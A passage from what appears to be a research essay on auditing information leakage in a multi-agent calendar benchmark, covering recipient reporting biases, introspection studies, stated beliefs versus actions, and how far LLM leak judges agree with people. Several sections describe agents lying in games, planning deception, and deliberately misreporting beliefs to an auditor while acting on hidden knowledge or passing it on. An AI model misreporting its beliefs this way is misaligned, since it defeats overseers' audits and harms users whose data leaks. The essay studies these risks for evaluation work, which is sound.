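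An empty inbox may be too easy a test, though, because a model might return all zeros when it sees no messages but start guessing once it has some text. Messages from a different game, like the substitutes that Zhang and Emu used for latent messages, would be a fairer baseline.

The auditor could also set the starting belief to the fraction of slots that are occupied, instead of 0.5. With 13 of 16 slots occupied, the belief starts at 13/16, so it can rise by at most 3/16 but fall by as much as 13/16. If a +1 moves the belief a third of the way to 1, it adds 1/16, and the constant "+1" scores 13/16, or about 0.81, instead of 4.33. News of a free slot then counts more than four times as much as news of an occupied one, which seems right for a busy calendar. But random reports still score 0.81 too, and the auditor has to assume that the recipient knew roughly how full the calendar was.

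The substitute messages are the most informative of these options because they measure a recipient's habits directly. The balanced difference is the one to use when the games are over and nobody can ask the recipients new questions.

### The recipients' part in a sender's score

A sender's privacy score consists of its recipients' reports, so two agents that send identical messages can get different scores if different models receive them.

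The belief changes that recipients report depend partly on their skill at inference. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted CalBench's tasks to test whether models can keep track of who knows what. The model reads a full account in which five agents announce their calendars and some of them later learn of a change, then states what a given agent believes about all 80 slots. Claude Opus 5.5 got every slot right in 100% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 97.0%, and Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in only 3.2%. An agent is therefore likely to score as leaking more if its recipients are good at inference. This is appropriate if the auditor wants to know what these particular recipients learned, but it distorts comparisons between senders.

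Models' habits in using rating scales also affect their self-reports. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a workplace questionnaire as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. The models used the ends of the scale much less than the real employees did. Their tendency to agree ranged from about half a standard deviation below the human average to 1.26 above it. Their consistency also varied when they answered the same questions 20 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which both play in CalBench, scored 0.93 and 0.67 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 Mini chose an extreme answer 2.4% of the time, compared with 27% for people.

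Rating an employee's attitudes is a different task from rating changes in belief about a calendar, so these numbers may not carry over. If they do, the fixed floor of 5 makes the effect worse. Suppose a sender's recipients together became certain about 12 slots. If they report a 3 each time, the total is 12 and the sender's score is 12 − 5 = 7. If they are equally certain but report a 1 each time, the total is 4, which is below the floor, so the score is 0.

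#### What mixed teams average out

CalBench's main results come from mixed teams of five. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini play in every game, and the fifth player is Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus or DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is an improvement on single-model teams, where a model that reports few belief changes as a recipient would look discreet as a sender. In a mixed team, any two senders share three recipients, whose reporting habits affect both senders' scores in much the same way.

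The remaining difference doesn't go away with more games, because no agent rates itself. Let $h_j$ be the credit that recipient $j$ gives each sender out of habit, and $H$ the sum for the whole team. Sender $i$ then receives $H - h_i$ in habitual credit, so the gap between senders $i$ and $k$ includes $h_k - h_i$. The model that reports belief changes most freely therefore inflates the other agents' scores but not its own.

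GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick share three of their four recipients, Claude and the two Gemini models, and each also rates the other. Fewer than four correct reports of ±1 per game would account for the 1.11-slot gap between their scores in games with varied costs. If GPT-5.4 Mini reports large numbers as rarely here as it did in the questionnaire, Llama's lead may be partly due to having it as a recipient. CalBench's public leaderboard also turns these scores into a competitive privacy rating, in which an agent's reports can lower its rivals' ratings but don't change its own scores.

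Mixing models also cannot remove habits that all of them share. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of their 37 models for each employee, the result resembled the human data less than any single model's answers did. They suggest that the models' errors run in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel them out. If every recipient avoids large numbers, the ranking of senders may still hold, but the amounts will be too low.

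Some comparisons avoid most of these problems. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek all have the same four recipients, so their scores are easier to compare with each other than with those of the four regular players. Zou and colleagues compared each agent with itself and found that it leaked 0.93 more slots per meeting when it spoke first than when it spoke later. The same four recipients rated the agent in both cases, so any constant over- or under-reporting cancels out. A bias would remain if recipients guess more freely about whichever agent spoke first.

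## What an agent's report of its own beliefs is evidence of

When agent 0 reports +2 for agent 3's slot 4 and the calendar has an errand there, agent 0 is right about the slot, but the calendar doesn't show how agent 0 arrived at +2. It may have drawn the conclusion when the babysitter message arrived, or it may have worked out what the message implied only when the question made it look back.

Agent 0's report is evidence of what it came to believe if it had already reached the conclusion before being asked. If it works out the answer only when asked, it is acting as a second judge of the transcript, with more context than the external one, and its report is evidence of what a reader with its calendar and message history could infer.

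The distinction is less sharp for a language model than for a person, who can remember what she thought when an email arrived. As a model processes its thread, it computes lists of numbers called activations, and any conclusion about slot 4 that it hasn't written down exists only in them. Activations depend on the text and on the model's weights, which stay fixed during the game. A second copy of the model given the same thread would therefore have essentially the same activations, while a different model would not, however carefully it read. So if agent 0 has privileged access (access to its own state that an outsider with the same visible evidence lacks), it has this advantage over other models but not over its own copies.

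If self-reports are readouts of the agent's state, agent 0 should report its beliefs more accurately than an equally capable outsider can infer them from the same thread, and its reports should follow its state even when the wording of the text suggests something else. If they are rereadings of the thread, the outsider should do just as well, and the same wording should mislead both.

### Tests of privileged access

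The best evidence for readouts comes from models that predict their own behavior. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether their answer to a given prompt would be an odd or an even number, without letting them write out the answer first. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behavior, trained GPT-4o on examples of Llama's behavior, and tested both on new sets of prompts. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

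They then trained the self-predicting GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new questions about itself. Where its behavior had changed, it predicted the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. Its self-predictions shifted with its behavior, as they should if they are a readout of the model's own state.

There are two reasons to doubt that this advantage carries over to CalBench's calendar tasks. First, the models were trained on 30,000 examples, and before that they did only about as well as always giving the most common answer. CalBench's recipients are off-the-shelf models without this training. Second, the advantage disappeared on the task most like reporting a change of belief, which was predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o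 was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. A CalBench recipient also has to report how someone else's words affected it.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard. A model's method of learning about itself counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that meets only weaker standards to a patient who wakes up, reads the thermometer that somebody used on him in his sleep, and announces that he has a fever. He is right, but anyone in the room could have learned the same thing by reading the thermometer.

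Their experiment also concerns temperature, here the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting was. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than guessing at either.

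This is the pattern to expect from rereading, but temperature is a slightly unfair test. The software applies it after the network finishes its calculation for each word, so there may be no internal state to read. A belief about slot 4, if agent 0 has one, is inside the network. The temperature reports were based on style rather than substance, and that problem carries over. A sender who complains at length about a packed week might get higher "occupied" ratings than one who calmly gives the same facts.

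#### Putting the state there

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided the problem of unknown internal states by putting known ones into the model. Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for the concept of bread. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before the word had appeared in its answer.

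Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the injection at the best strength and in the best part of the network. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injected patterns didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which suggests that its successes didn't come from a general push toward saying yes.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking about a past round. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept into the activations from just before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so rereading it can't explain the difference.

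Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and one type of failure is directly relevant to privacy audits. With "ocean" injected, the model reported that it detected nothing, then added that the ocean was calm. The injected state had influenced its words even though it reported no such state. Similarly, a recipient could return 0 for slot 4 and still avoid that slot in the next round.

#### The case against

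Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such experiments establish less than they seem to. They start with studies in which a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its own activations. In one study, about beliefs, the model reads something that contradicts what it learned in training, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and predicts which of three grades describes how strongly its activations favor one of the two answers. Llama 3 70B was right 46% and 54% of the time on two versions of the task, compared with about a third for random guessing.

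Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the model's starting representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model processed the sentence. The classifier got 50% and 55% on the two versions, beating Gemma 3 27B on both. A model could therefore have done this well from the names alone, perhaps from how common they are, without using its activations about the conflict.

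Singh and colleagues object that a model can get a perfect score on Lindsey's injection test just by noticing that something is odd, because its activations are unusual only on the trials where someone has altered them. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody altered its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result on the original test, but they also often reported an injected thought after these prompts. When the models could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

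In Lindsey's defense, Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude models that did best in the original study, and detecting an oddity isn't enough to identify it as being about bread. But a model already inclined to talk about bread may well name it after reporting that something is wrong. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success on these tests doesn't establish introspection, not that models lack it. They accept that Binder and colleagues' result involves privileged access, but suggest that the models may be running through their own behavior internally and reading off the answer, without representing their states as states.

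For a privacy audit, agent 0's answer about slot 4 needs only to depend on the same state as its next move. The agent could meet that condition by running through its own behavior, so an auditor can leave open that last dispute about whether the agent represents its belief as a belief.

### Beliefs and changes of belief

Agent 0 may not need introspection to report what it believes. A person asked whether she believes it will rain usually thinks about the weather, not about her mind. Agent 0 can likewise think about slot 4 and report what it concludes. If it would make the same inference when choosing a slot, its conclusion is good evidence of its belief, even though it had no privileged access to its own mind.

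In CalBench, agent 0 has to report how its belief has changed, but considering slot 4 gives it only its present belief. It also has to work out what it would have said before the round, from a thread that now includes the round's messages. The evidence for introspection is weakest for questions like this, about an agent's own past state.

The auditor can avoid this by copying agent 0's thread as it stood before the round and again as it stood after, then asking each copy how likely it is that slot 4 is occupied. If the answers are 60% and 85%, the change is 25 points, and neither copy has to recall what it believed earlier. The VPS formula takes probabilities, so this would also remove the need to convert from a seven-point scale. However, it doubles the number of questions, and the difference between two noisy answers is noisier than either, so the auditor would want to ask each question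 several times.

### Stated beliefs and actions

An agent's choices can help show whether its stated belief describes what guides it. Suppose that on 100 occasions agent 0 reports a 60% chance that a slot is occupied, then avoids the slot on 50 of them and proposes it on the other 50. If the 60% reflected all of agent 0's information, its choices couldn't separate occupied slots from free ones, and about 30 slots in each group would be occupied. Suppose instead that 40 of the avoided slots and 20 of the proposed ones are occupied. The reports are still perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 slots were occupied, but agent 0 must have had information that it used and didn't report.

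Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, made this into a formal test. With $a$ for the action, $\theta$ for the true state of the world and $p$ for the stated probability, an honest and complete report requires

$$a \perp \theta \mid p,$$

which means that once the stated belief is known, the action carries no further information about the world. They prove that this holds for a very broad class of roughly rational agents, whatever those agents want. The auditor therefore doesn't have to know what agent 0 is trying to achieve.

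The test covered GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. Each model gave a probability for a patient's condition and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, so the models' actions contained information that their stated probabilities left out.

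The gaps were mostly modest. When Yamin and colleagues predicted the true condition from both the stated probability and the action, the prediction error was lower than with the probability alone, by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for the others. The models' choices also mostly moved in the expected direction as their stated probabilities rose, with a clear violation in only one of 16 combinations (Llama 4 Scout on fever).

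#### Information that the model doesn't state

A model may also have information that shows up in neither its words nor its choices. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such information in three open models that played repeated two-player games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player secretly doesn't know the word that everyone else is hinting at. They asked each model about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict the same facts from its activations.

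The internal probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four cases out of five. The exception, the secret word in The Chameleon, may be an artifact of the cruder probe used there, because the usual kind doesn't suit an open-ended set of words. A similar probe given only the raw facts in the prompt did about as well as the internal probes on an opponent's strategy, but stayed near chance on the Nash equilibrium (the pair of strategies that neither player would want to change on their own). For the equilibrium at least, the models had done some inference that didn't show up in their answers.

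The researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so what the probes found may not be what the models believed. A probe shows the most that this kind of reader could extract from the activations, and the model itself may not be able to extract as much. Playing optimally on what the probes found would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games, so the models were leaving much of that information unused. If agent 0's activations encode slot 4 but its answers and moves never reflect it, an auditor could reasonably say that agent 0 hasn't learned about slot 4 in any sense that affects agent 3's user.

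#### Evidence in favor of stated beliefs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reach a more favorable conclusion. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and the game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out from one another's messages who the werewolf is. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out or accept a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back.

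For the most capable models, a single stated probability did nearly as well as the number inferred from all the other answers. Each was scored by how often it put a pair of cases in the right order, which guessing does half the time. For the best models, the stated probability recovered more than 90% of the inferred number's improvement over chance. If the inferred number got 90% of pairs right and the stated probability got 87%, for example, the stated probability would have recovered 37 of the 40 points above chance, or about 93%. Weak models' stated probabilities were much poorer guides to their decisions, which were themselves less consistent.

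These results don't contradict the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, because the two papers, which share Bryan Wilder as an author, tested different things. The conditional-independence test checks whether the stated probability captures everything behind the action. A report with any noise fails, because the action then carries some of the information that the noise hid. Smolin and Wilder measured how much of the belief the report captures. A thermometer with random errors of half a degree would fail the first kind of test but do very well on the second.

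There was plenty of this noise. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Yamin and colleagues collected beliefs and actions in separate conversations, so their models may have reasoned one way before stating a probability and another way before acting, which could produce a failure even without any hidden knowledge.

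CalBench's rating scale would also fail the strict test, even if the recipient were perfectly honest and self-aware. The scale has only seven points, so beliefs of somewhat different strength have to share a rating, while the recipient's choices can still reflect the difference. A failure on CalBench data would therefore mean little by itself, and the size of the gap would be more informative.

Differences between models account for much of the rest. Sobotka and colleagues' main results come from open models of at most 70 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Scout shows the largest gap in Yamin and colleagues' results. CalBench includes models as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also Llama 4 Maverick, which is from the same family as Scout. Its self-reports probably vary in quality, so an auditor shouldn't assume that all recipients are as reliable as the better ones. None of these experiments tested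 a recipient that rates 64 slots at once.

### How asking affects the answer

Experimenters have long known that asking people about their beliefs can change what those people do next. CalBench avoids this by keeping its questions out of the agents' threads, so the questions don't affect how the agents play the game. But an agent can still form the belief it reports only because it was asked.

Lindsey's injection experiments show how much a model's self-report can depend on the prompt. When the prompt explained what an injected thought was, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. When the prompt only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. The injected states were the same, so the explanation must have helped the model detect them.

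An auditor could first ask one copy of agent 0 an open question, such as what it learned about the others' calendars this round, and then give another copy the full form. If the first copy mentions slot 4, agent 0 probably had it in mind already. If only the second copy reports a belief about slot 4, the form may have prompted the inference. In CalBench's favor, recipients left the great majority of ratings at zero, so the form doesn't seem to lead them to infer something about every slot it lists.

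Reports can also drift as a conversation gets longer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) had models repeat the same neutral sentence for 50 turns, with a score after each one, and asked them outside that conversation whether the sentence was positive or negative. The share of "positive" answers rose over the turns even when the scores were random. Readings from the models' activations drifted upward too, so the answers may have reflected a real change, but no information about the sentence had caused it. In a five-round game, the auditor should therefore measure, separately for each round, what recipients report when they receive no informative messages.

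#### When the protocol supplies the plan

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six classic games for ten rounds. Each round, an agent privately wrote down what it intended to do and what it planned to announce, then made its announcement, then acted. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agent had already written in its private plan that it would break its announcement in more than 90% of these cases.

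That result is weaker evidence of planned deception than it appears, because the private plan is text that the model wrote on request. Shi and colleagues call the premeditation "self-reported" for that reason. The protocol also asks for the intended action and the planned announcement as separate items, which may suggest announcing one thing and doing another to an agent that had never thought of it.

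In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such plans come from the agents or from the protocol. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and could write whatever they liked. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy, yet even agents with fully aligned goals were deceptive in 28.65% of their messages. But these agents had 4.23 rounds of impulsive deception for every round of planned deception, while competitive agents had 4.01 planned rounds for every impulsive one.

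So the protocol isn't the whole explanation, since competitive agents often planned deception without a form that invited it. But in 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception, they sent no deceptive message and only withheld information. The earlier protocol could hardly have found this, because it required an announcement every round. The model, the game and the agents' goals also changed along with the protocol, so the comparison doesn't isolate the protocol's effect. Measuring how many of the plans the form produced would require running the same game with and without it.

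Belief reports are also limited to what the form covers. If CalBench's form covers only occupied slots, a recipient that has mainly learned that agent 3 strongly dislikes moving its errands cannot report this.

### Reasons to misreport

Zou and colleagues assume that agents report truthfully, which is reasonable in their game because a recipient gains nothing by hiding what it learned. The assumption would be much harder to justify for a deployed agent. If a company's purchasing agent has worked out a seller's lowest acceptable price, the company would rather the agent not tell the seller's auditor. If a privacy rule forbids the company from collecting certain facts, its agent has even more reason to claim that it learned nothing.

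Scoring reports against the truth does not prevent this, because a recipient that answers 0 for every slot never contradicts the calendar but makes every sender look discreet.

The recipient's actions may still reveal what it leaves out of its report. If agent 0 reports nothing and then avoids agent 3's undisclosed errands more often than chance would predict, the conditional-independence test will detect this. Yamin and colleagues warn that a sophisticated agent could pass the test while deliberately misreporting. It would have to act as if it knew only what it had reported, and so give up some of the benefit of what it had learned, at least in the choices the auditor can see. It could still save the information for later or pass it to another agent.

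Experimenters often pay people for accurate reports under a rule that makes honesty their best strategy. Credibly promising payment to a language model is hard, so Yamin and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent and told the models that squared error would determine their score. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers changed about as much as they did between repeated runs of the ordinary prompt. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed considerably more, which suggests sensitivity to wording rather than more honest reporting.

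An auditor also can't rely on a model's record in other settings. In *When Agents Lie*, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 agents kept all 1,000 of their announcements in a game where the whole group's reward depends on its least hard-working member. In a game where one player has to give up some reward for everyone's benefit, they broke 61.9% of their announcements. False statements also don't always have an obvious motive. Llama 4 Maverick agents sharing a restaurant bill announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one in 98.4% of cases. They benefited from ordering the cheap dish, but it is hard to see what the false announcements added. The agents made these statements to other players, not to a researcher, and models may treat the two audiences differently.

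### When a self-report deserves trust

The most useful check an auditor can run on a recipient is to compare its reports with its later moves in the same kind of task. CalBench collects ratings at the end of each round and slot choices in the next, so the data should already exist. The auditor could take all the cells to which agent 0 gave the same rating and test whether the slots it then proposed were free more often than the ones it avoided. The auditor would have to allow for agent 0's own calendar, which also limits its choices, and for errands that the senders had offered to move. A small remaining difference would mean that the ratings capture most of what agent 0 acts on. A large one would mean that agent 0 has learned more than it reports, whether or not it is trying to hide anything.

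A good result still wouldn't show that agent 0 has special insight into itself. To test that, the auditor would have to give a different model agent 0's full thread, ask it what agent 0 believes, and compare how well the two sets of answers predict agent 0's moves. If the other model does equally well, agent 0's report is as trustworthy as any well-informed reader's, and the auditor can use another reader when agent 0 is unavailable or has a stake in the answer. The auditor needs agent 0's own report only if it predicts the moves better.

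A report of no change also needs more checking than a report of a change. If a recipient's reports of a change are right more often than uninformed ones would be, they are decent evidence of a leak, whatever the recipient's motives. A report of no change is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, since the recipient may have been unable or unwilling to report what it noticed. Agent 0's answer of 0 for slot 4 is convincing only if, in games where its own calendar leaves that slot free, it also keeps proposing slot 4 about as often as it would have without the babysitter message.

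## What an external judge reads well and badly

An auditor who doubts agent 0's answer about slot 4 can give the babysitter message to an external judge instead. The judge's answers are useful only if it reads messages about as well as a competent person does. Researchers usually check this by having people label a sample of the same messages. In recent checks, agreement between judges and people ranged from nearly perfect to barely above chance.

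### The parts of a judge

A judge's prompt determines what the judge sees, what it should count as a leak and how it should answer. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) includes its judge's full prompt. The benchmark puts an assistant in a group chat of coworkers, where it speaks for one of them. The assistant's notes on its user's earlier private conversations include something sensitive, such as a pregnancy or a visa problem. The chat ends with a reasonable question, such as whether the user can travel next month.

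The judge gets the sensitive topic, the relevant sentences from the notes, and the assistant's reply. It picks out the private details in the notes and checks whether the reply conveys any of them, verbatim or paraphrased. It returns a rationale of at most two sentences, a YES or NO, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Much of the prompt is about what not to count. The judge must answer NO if the reply is vague or only loosely related to the topic, or if "detecting leakage requires subtle interpretation".

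Other judges are given more information. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants with access to a user's chats, emails and purchases, some of which contain secrets, such as a surprise party that only certain friends know about. The judge is given the secret, the list of people who may know it, the whole conversation and the assistant's last response. Three models judge separately, and the majority decides.

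Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, a benchmark of office tasks in applications such as Gmail and Slack. Their judge, GPT-5.4, gets a log of what the agent did and a "contract" that lists each protected fact, its exact value and the people who must not receive it. To report a leak, the judge has to name the leaked value, where it went and at which step. This requirement probably reduces false alarms, since the judge can't report a leak on a general impression. In *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), an agent retrieves company documents and writes a message for a colleague or a client. The judge, GPT-5.2, takes one retrieved item at a time and decides whether the message disclosed it.

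All four judges receive the private fact before they read the message, so they look for it in the text. CalBench's judge has to work out what the messages imply without seeing the calendar.

### Two accuracies

A single accuracy figure for a judge can mislead, because the judge may do much better on explicit disclosures than on inferable ones. Suppose it detects 95% of the facts that messages state outright and 30% of those a reader could only infer. Two agents each leak 100 facts. The first states 90 of them and hints at 10, and the judge finds about 89. The second states 40 and hints at 60, and the judge finds 56. The second agent looks far more discreet, although a competent reader would learn just as much from its messages. An agent trained against this judge might learn to hint at facts instead of stating them, and its measured leakage would fall without any gain in privacy.

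There is good evidence that language models notice explicit disclosure. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave five models 322 snippets of chat and asked whether each one revealed anything secret or confidential. Half of the snippets contained a secret that someone had explicitly shared, and the other half came from conversations with no secret in them. Four of the models found all 161 secrets, and Qwen3-30B missed one. False alarms varied more, from none for Qwen3-30B and Kimi K2 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two kinds of snippet are easy to tell apart, but the models were not especially strong either. An auditor can therefore expect a capable judge to notice explicit disclosures like the one in the babysitter interview.

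Inferable disclosure is harder to score because no sentence states the information. A human labeler has to decide what a competent reader would conclude, and a labeler's error looks the same as an error by the judge. A check therefore needs at least two people who label the same messages separately.

### Agreement with people

Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) checked two judges in *BodhiPromptShield*. They built the first to decide whether a reader could still learn a fact from a text after a privacy filter had altered it. The second comes with PrivacyLens, an earlier benchmark of whether agents reveal secrets when they act for users. The table lists both with the four judges above. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for three or more raters.

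| Judge | What counts as a leak | Human-labeled sample | Judge against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyBench, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | The secret's core details, revealed explicitly and completely | 100 conversations, one person | 93% agreement | No second person |
| AgentCIScope by task, Guo and colleagues | At least one protected fact reaches someone who must not have it | 50 tasks | 92.0%, kappa 0.83 | Not reported |
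| AgentCIScope by attribute, Guo and colleagues | The given fact reaches someone who must not have it | 157 protected facts | 95.5%, kappa 0.887 | Not reported |
| MuPPET, Ruzzetti and colleagues | A private detail, stated or strongly and directly implied | 103 replies from three models | 94.2% to 96.2%, kappa 0.869 to 0.922 | Not reported |
| CI-Work, Fu and colleagues | The agent's final message uses a sensitive item | Roughly 360 judgments, three people | 88.0% against the majority | 84% to 86%, Fleiss' kappa 0.658 |
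| Inferability judge, Ma and colleagues | A reader would still learn or confidently infer the fact | 102 items | 58.8%, kappa 0.087 | 87.3%, kappa 0.739 |
| PrivacyLens judge, rechecked by Ma and colleagues | The agent's action leaked the given secret | 120 decisions, two people | 75.0% and 75.8%, kappa 0.500 and 0.517 | 95.8%, kappa 0.917 |

(The sample size for CI-Work is an estimate. Its judge differed from the majority in 43 cases, and these were 12% of the total.)

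Some of the figures in the first five rows are less reassuring than they look. PrivacyBench reports raw agreement but not kappa, and leaks are uncommon in its conversations. The judges flagged about 10% of targeted conversations, averaged over its two kinds of prompt. The judge and the human disagreed on seven of the 100 sampled conversations, and in all seven the assistant had revealed part of the secret or a strong hint. The human marked these as "no leak", as the strict definition requires, so the judge must have flagged them. If the sample had the average mix of prompts, the judge flagged about ten conversations and the human confirmed only three. Kappa would then be about 0.44, and a judge that always answered "no leak" would have agreed with the human 97 times. If the whole sample came from the leakier of the two prompts, the judge flagged about 16, the human confirmed nine, and kappa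 would be about 0.68. The labels would show which estimate is closer.

CI-Work's judge agreed with the three annotators individually in 83% to 91% of cases, and the annotators agreed with one another in 84% to 86%. The judge was therefore about as close to people as they were to each other, and no judge could have done much better than its 88% on these labels. But 38 of its 43 errors were missed leaks, and only five were false alarms. Fu and colleagues say to treat their leak rates as a lower bound and suggest that the true rates may be "modestly higher".

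The gap may be more than modest. The annotators' agreement and kappa imply that they marked about a third of the 360 items as disclosed. Two thirds would also fit the arithmetic, but that is far above any leak rate in the benchmark. The judge missed 38 of those roughly 120 disclosed items, or about three in ten. A judge can agree with people 88% of the time and still miss a large share of the leaks, because most of the agreement comes from items that nobody disclosed.

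AgentCIScope has the most convincing figures, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the clear contracts and the requirement to refer to the leaked content. The leaks were probably also easy to see. The researchers reworded the tasks to encourage leaks, for example by asking the agent to keep to the wording of its sources. In one task, a recruiting coordinator's agent had to update an engineering manager on job candidates "using the source wording", and its email included a candidate's misdemeanor record from a background check. The researchers then kept only the tasks on which a trial agent had leaked something. The same judge probably identified those leaks, in which case leaks too subtle for it to detect were less likely to enter the benchmark.

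MuPPET excludes most inferable disclosure by definition, and its utility score rewards replies that reflect the user's private constraints without giving the reason. For example, an assistant whose user is pregnant might answer that she would rather not travel next month. The judge should answer NO, and a person who applies the same rule will too, so the case adds to their measured agreement. But a colleague who already suspected the pregnancy might infer it from that reply. Under this rule, a perfect judge would flag agent 3's babysitter interview and answer NO for slot 4.

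### Judging what a reader could infer

Ma and colleagues tested the harder question on logs of agents at work, each containing marked sensitive facts. They passed the logs through privacy filters. Most of these replace details such as names and addresses with neutral labels, and one substitutes plausible false values. The judge, Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, was given a version of a log and one fact, without the original for comparison. It had to decide whether a reader would still learn the fact or confidently infer it. It made 3,564 judgments on 200 logs, each in its original form and five filtered versions.

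A person then answered the same question for 102 items, 17 from each version, without knowing the judge's answer or which filter had produced the text. The person considered all 17 facts inferable from the unfiltered logs. For four of the filters, the share of facts the person considered inferable fell to between 24% and 53%. The judge's answers hardly changed across versions.

The researchers gave the 102 items to three more models to see whether a different one would do better. They published each judge's kappa and how often it answered "inferable", which is enough to work out the counts below. The person had called 59 of the items inferable and 43 not.

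| Rater | Inferable facts recognized, of 59 | Other facts cleared, of 43 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 15 | 43 | 0.223 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50 | 10 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54 | 9 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 40 | 0.491 |
| Second human reader | 52 | 37 | 0.739 |

The 8B model never labeled a fact inferable when it wasn't, but it missed three quarters of the inferable facts. The 27B and 32B models caught most of the inferable facts but also labeled most of the others inferable. Only the largest model distinguished the two reasonably well, and it still missed 24 of the 59 inferable facts.

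The 27B judge's errors also explain why it made the filters look useless. It answered "inferable" for 85% of the facts that were inferable and 77% of those that weren't. At those rates, a text from which every fact is inferable would score 85% and one from which 24% are inferable would score 79%, so a real difference of 76 percentage points would shrink to about six.

These results come from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors supplied the main set of labels. The low kappas don't seem to be due to that author's judgment, though. The second reader in the table, who was not an author, labeled all 102 items from scratch, and the 27B judge did about as badly against those labels (0.120). The small sample is a bigger weakness. With 17 items per version, the 53% figure for one filter has a confidence interval from 29% to 76%. All four judges are open models from 2024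 and 2025, the largest with 70 billion parameters. A current frontier model might do much better, and the improvement at 70B gives some reason to expect that.

### Does the distinction explain the pattern?

At first sight, the seven results in the table suggest that judges are good at detecting explicit disclosure and bad at detecting disclosure that has to be inferred. The disagreements in the better studies fit this pattern too. All seven disagreements in PrivacyBench were about partial disclosures or hints, and Fu and colleagues describe the cases their judge missed as subtle.

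The recheck of PrivacyLens is harder to explain. Its judge had to decide whether an agent's action leaked a particular secret, which is close to what the successful judges did. The two human readers found this easy, disagreeing on only five of 120 decisions. On the 115 where they agreed, the judge gave the opposite answer 27 times. Some of those leaks may have been hints, because a filter that hides a person's name can still leave in what the person did. But if the readers agreed this often, the errors came from the judge rather than from an ambiguous question.

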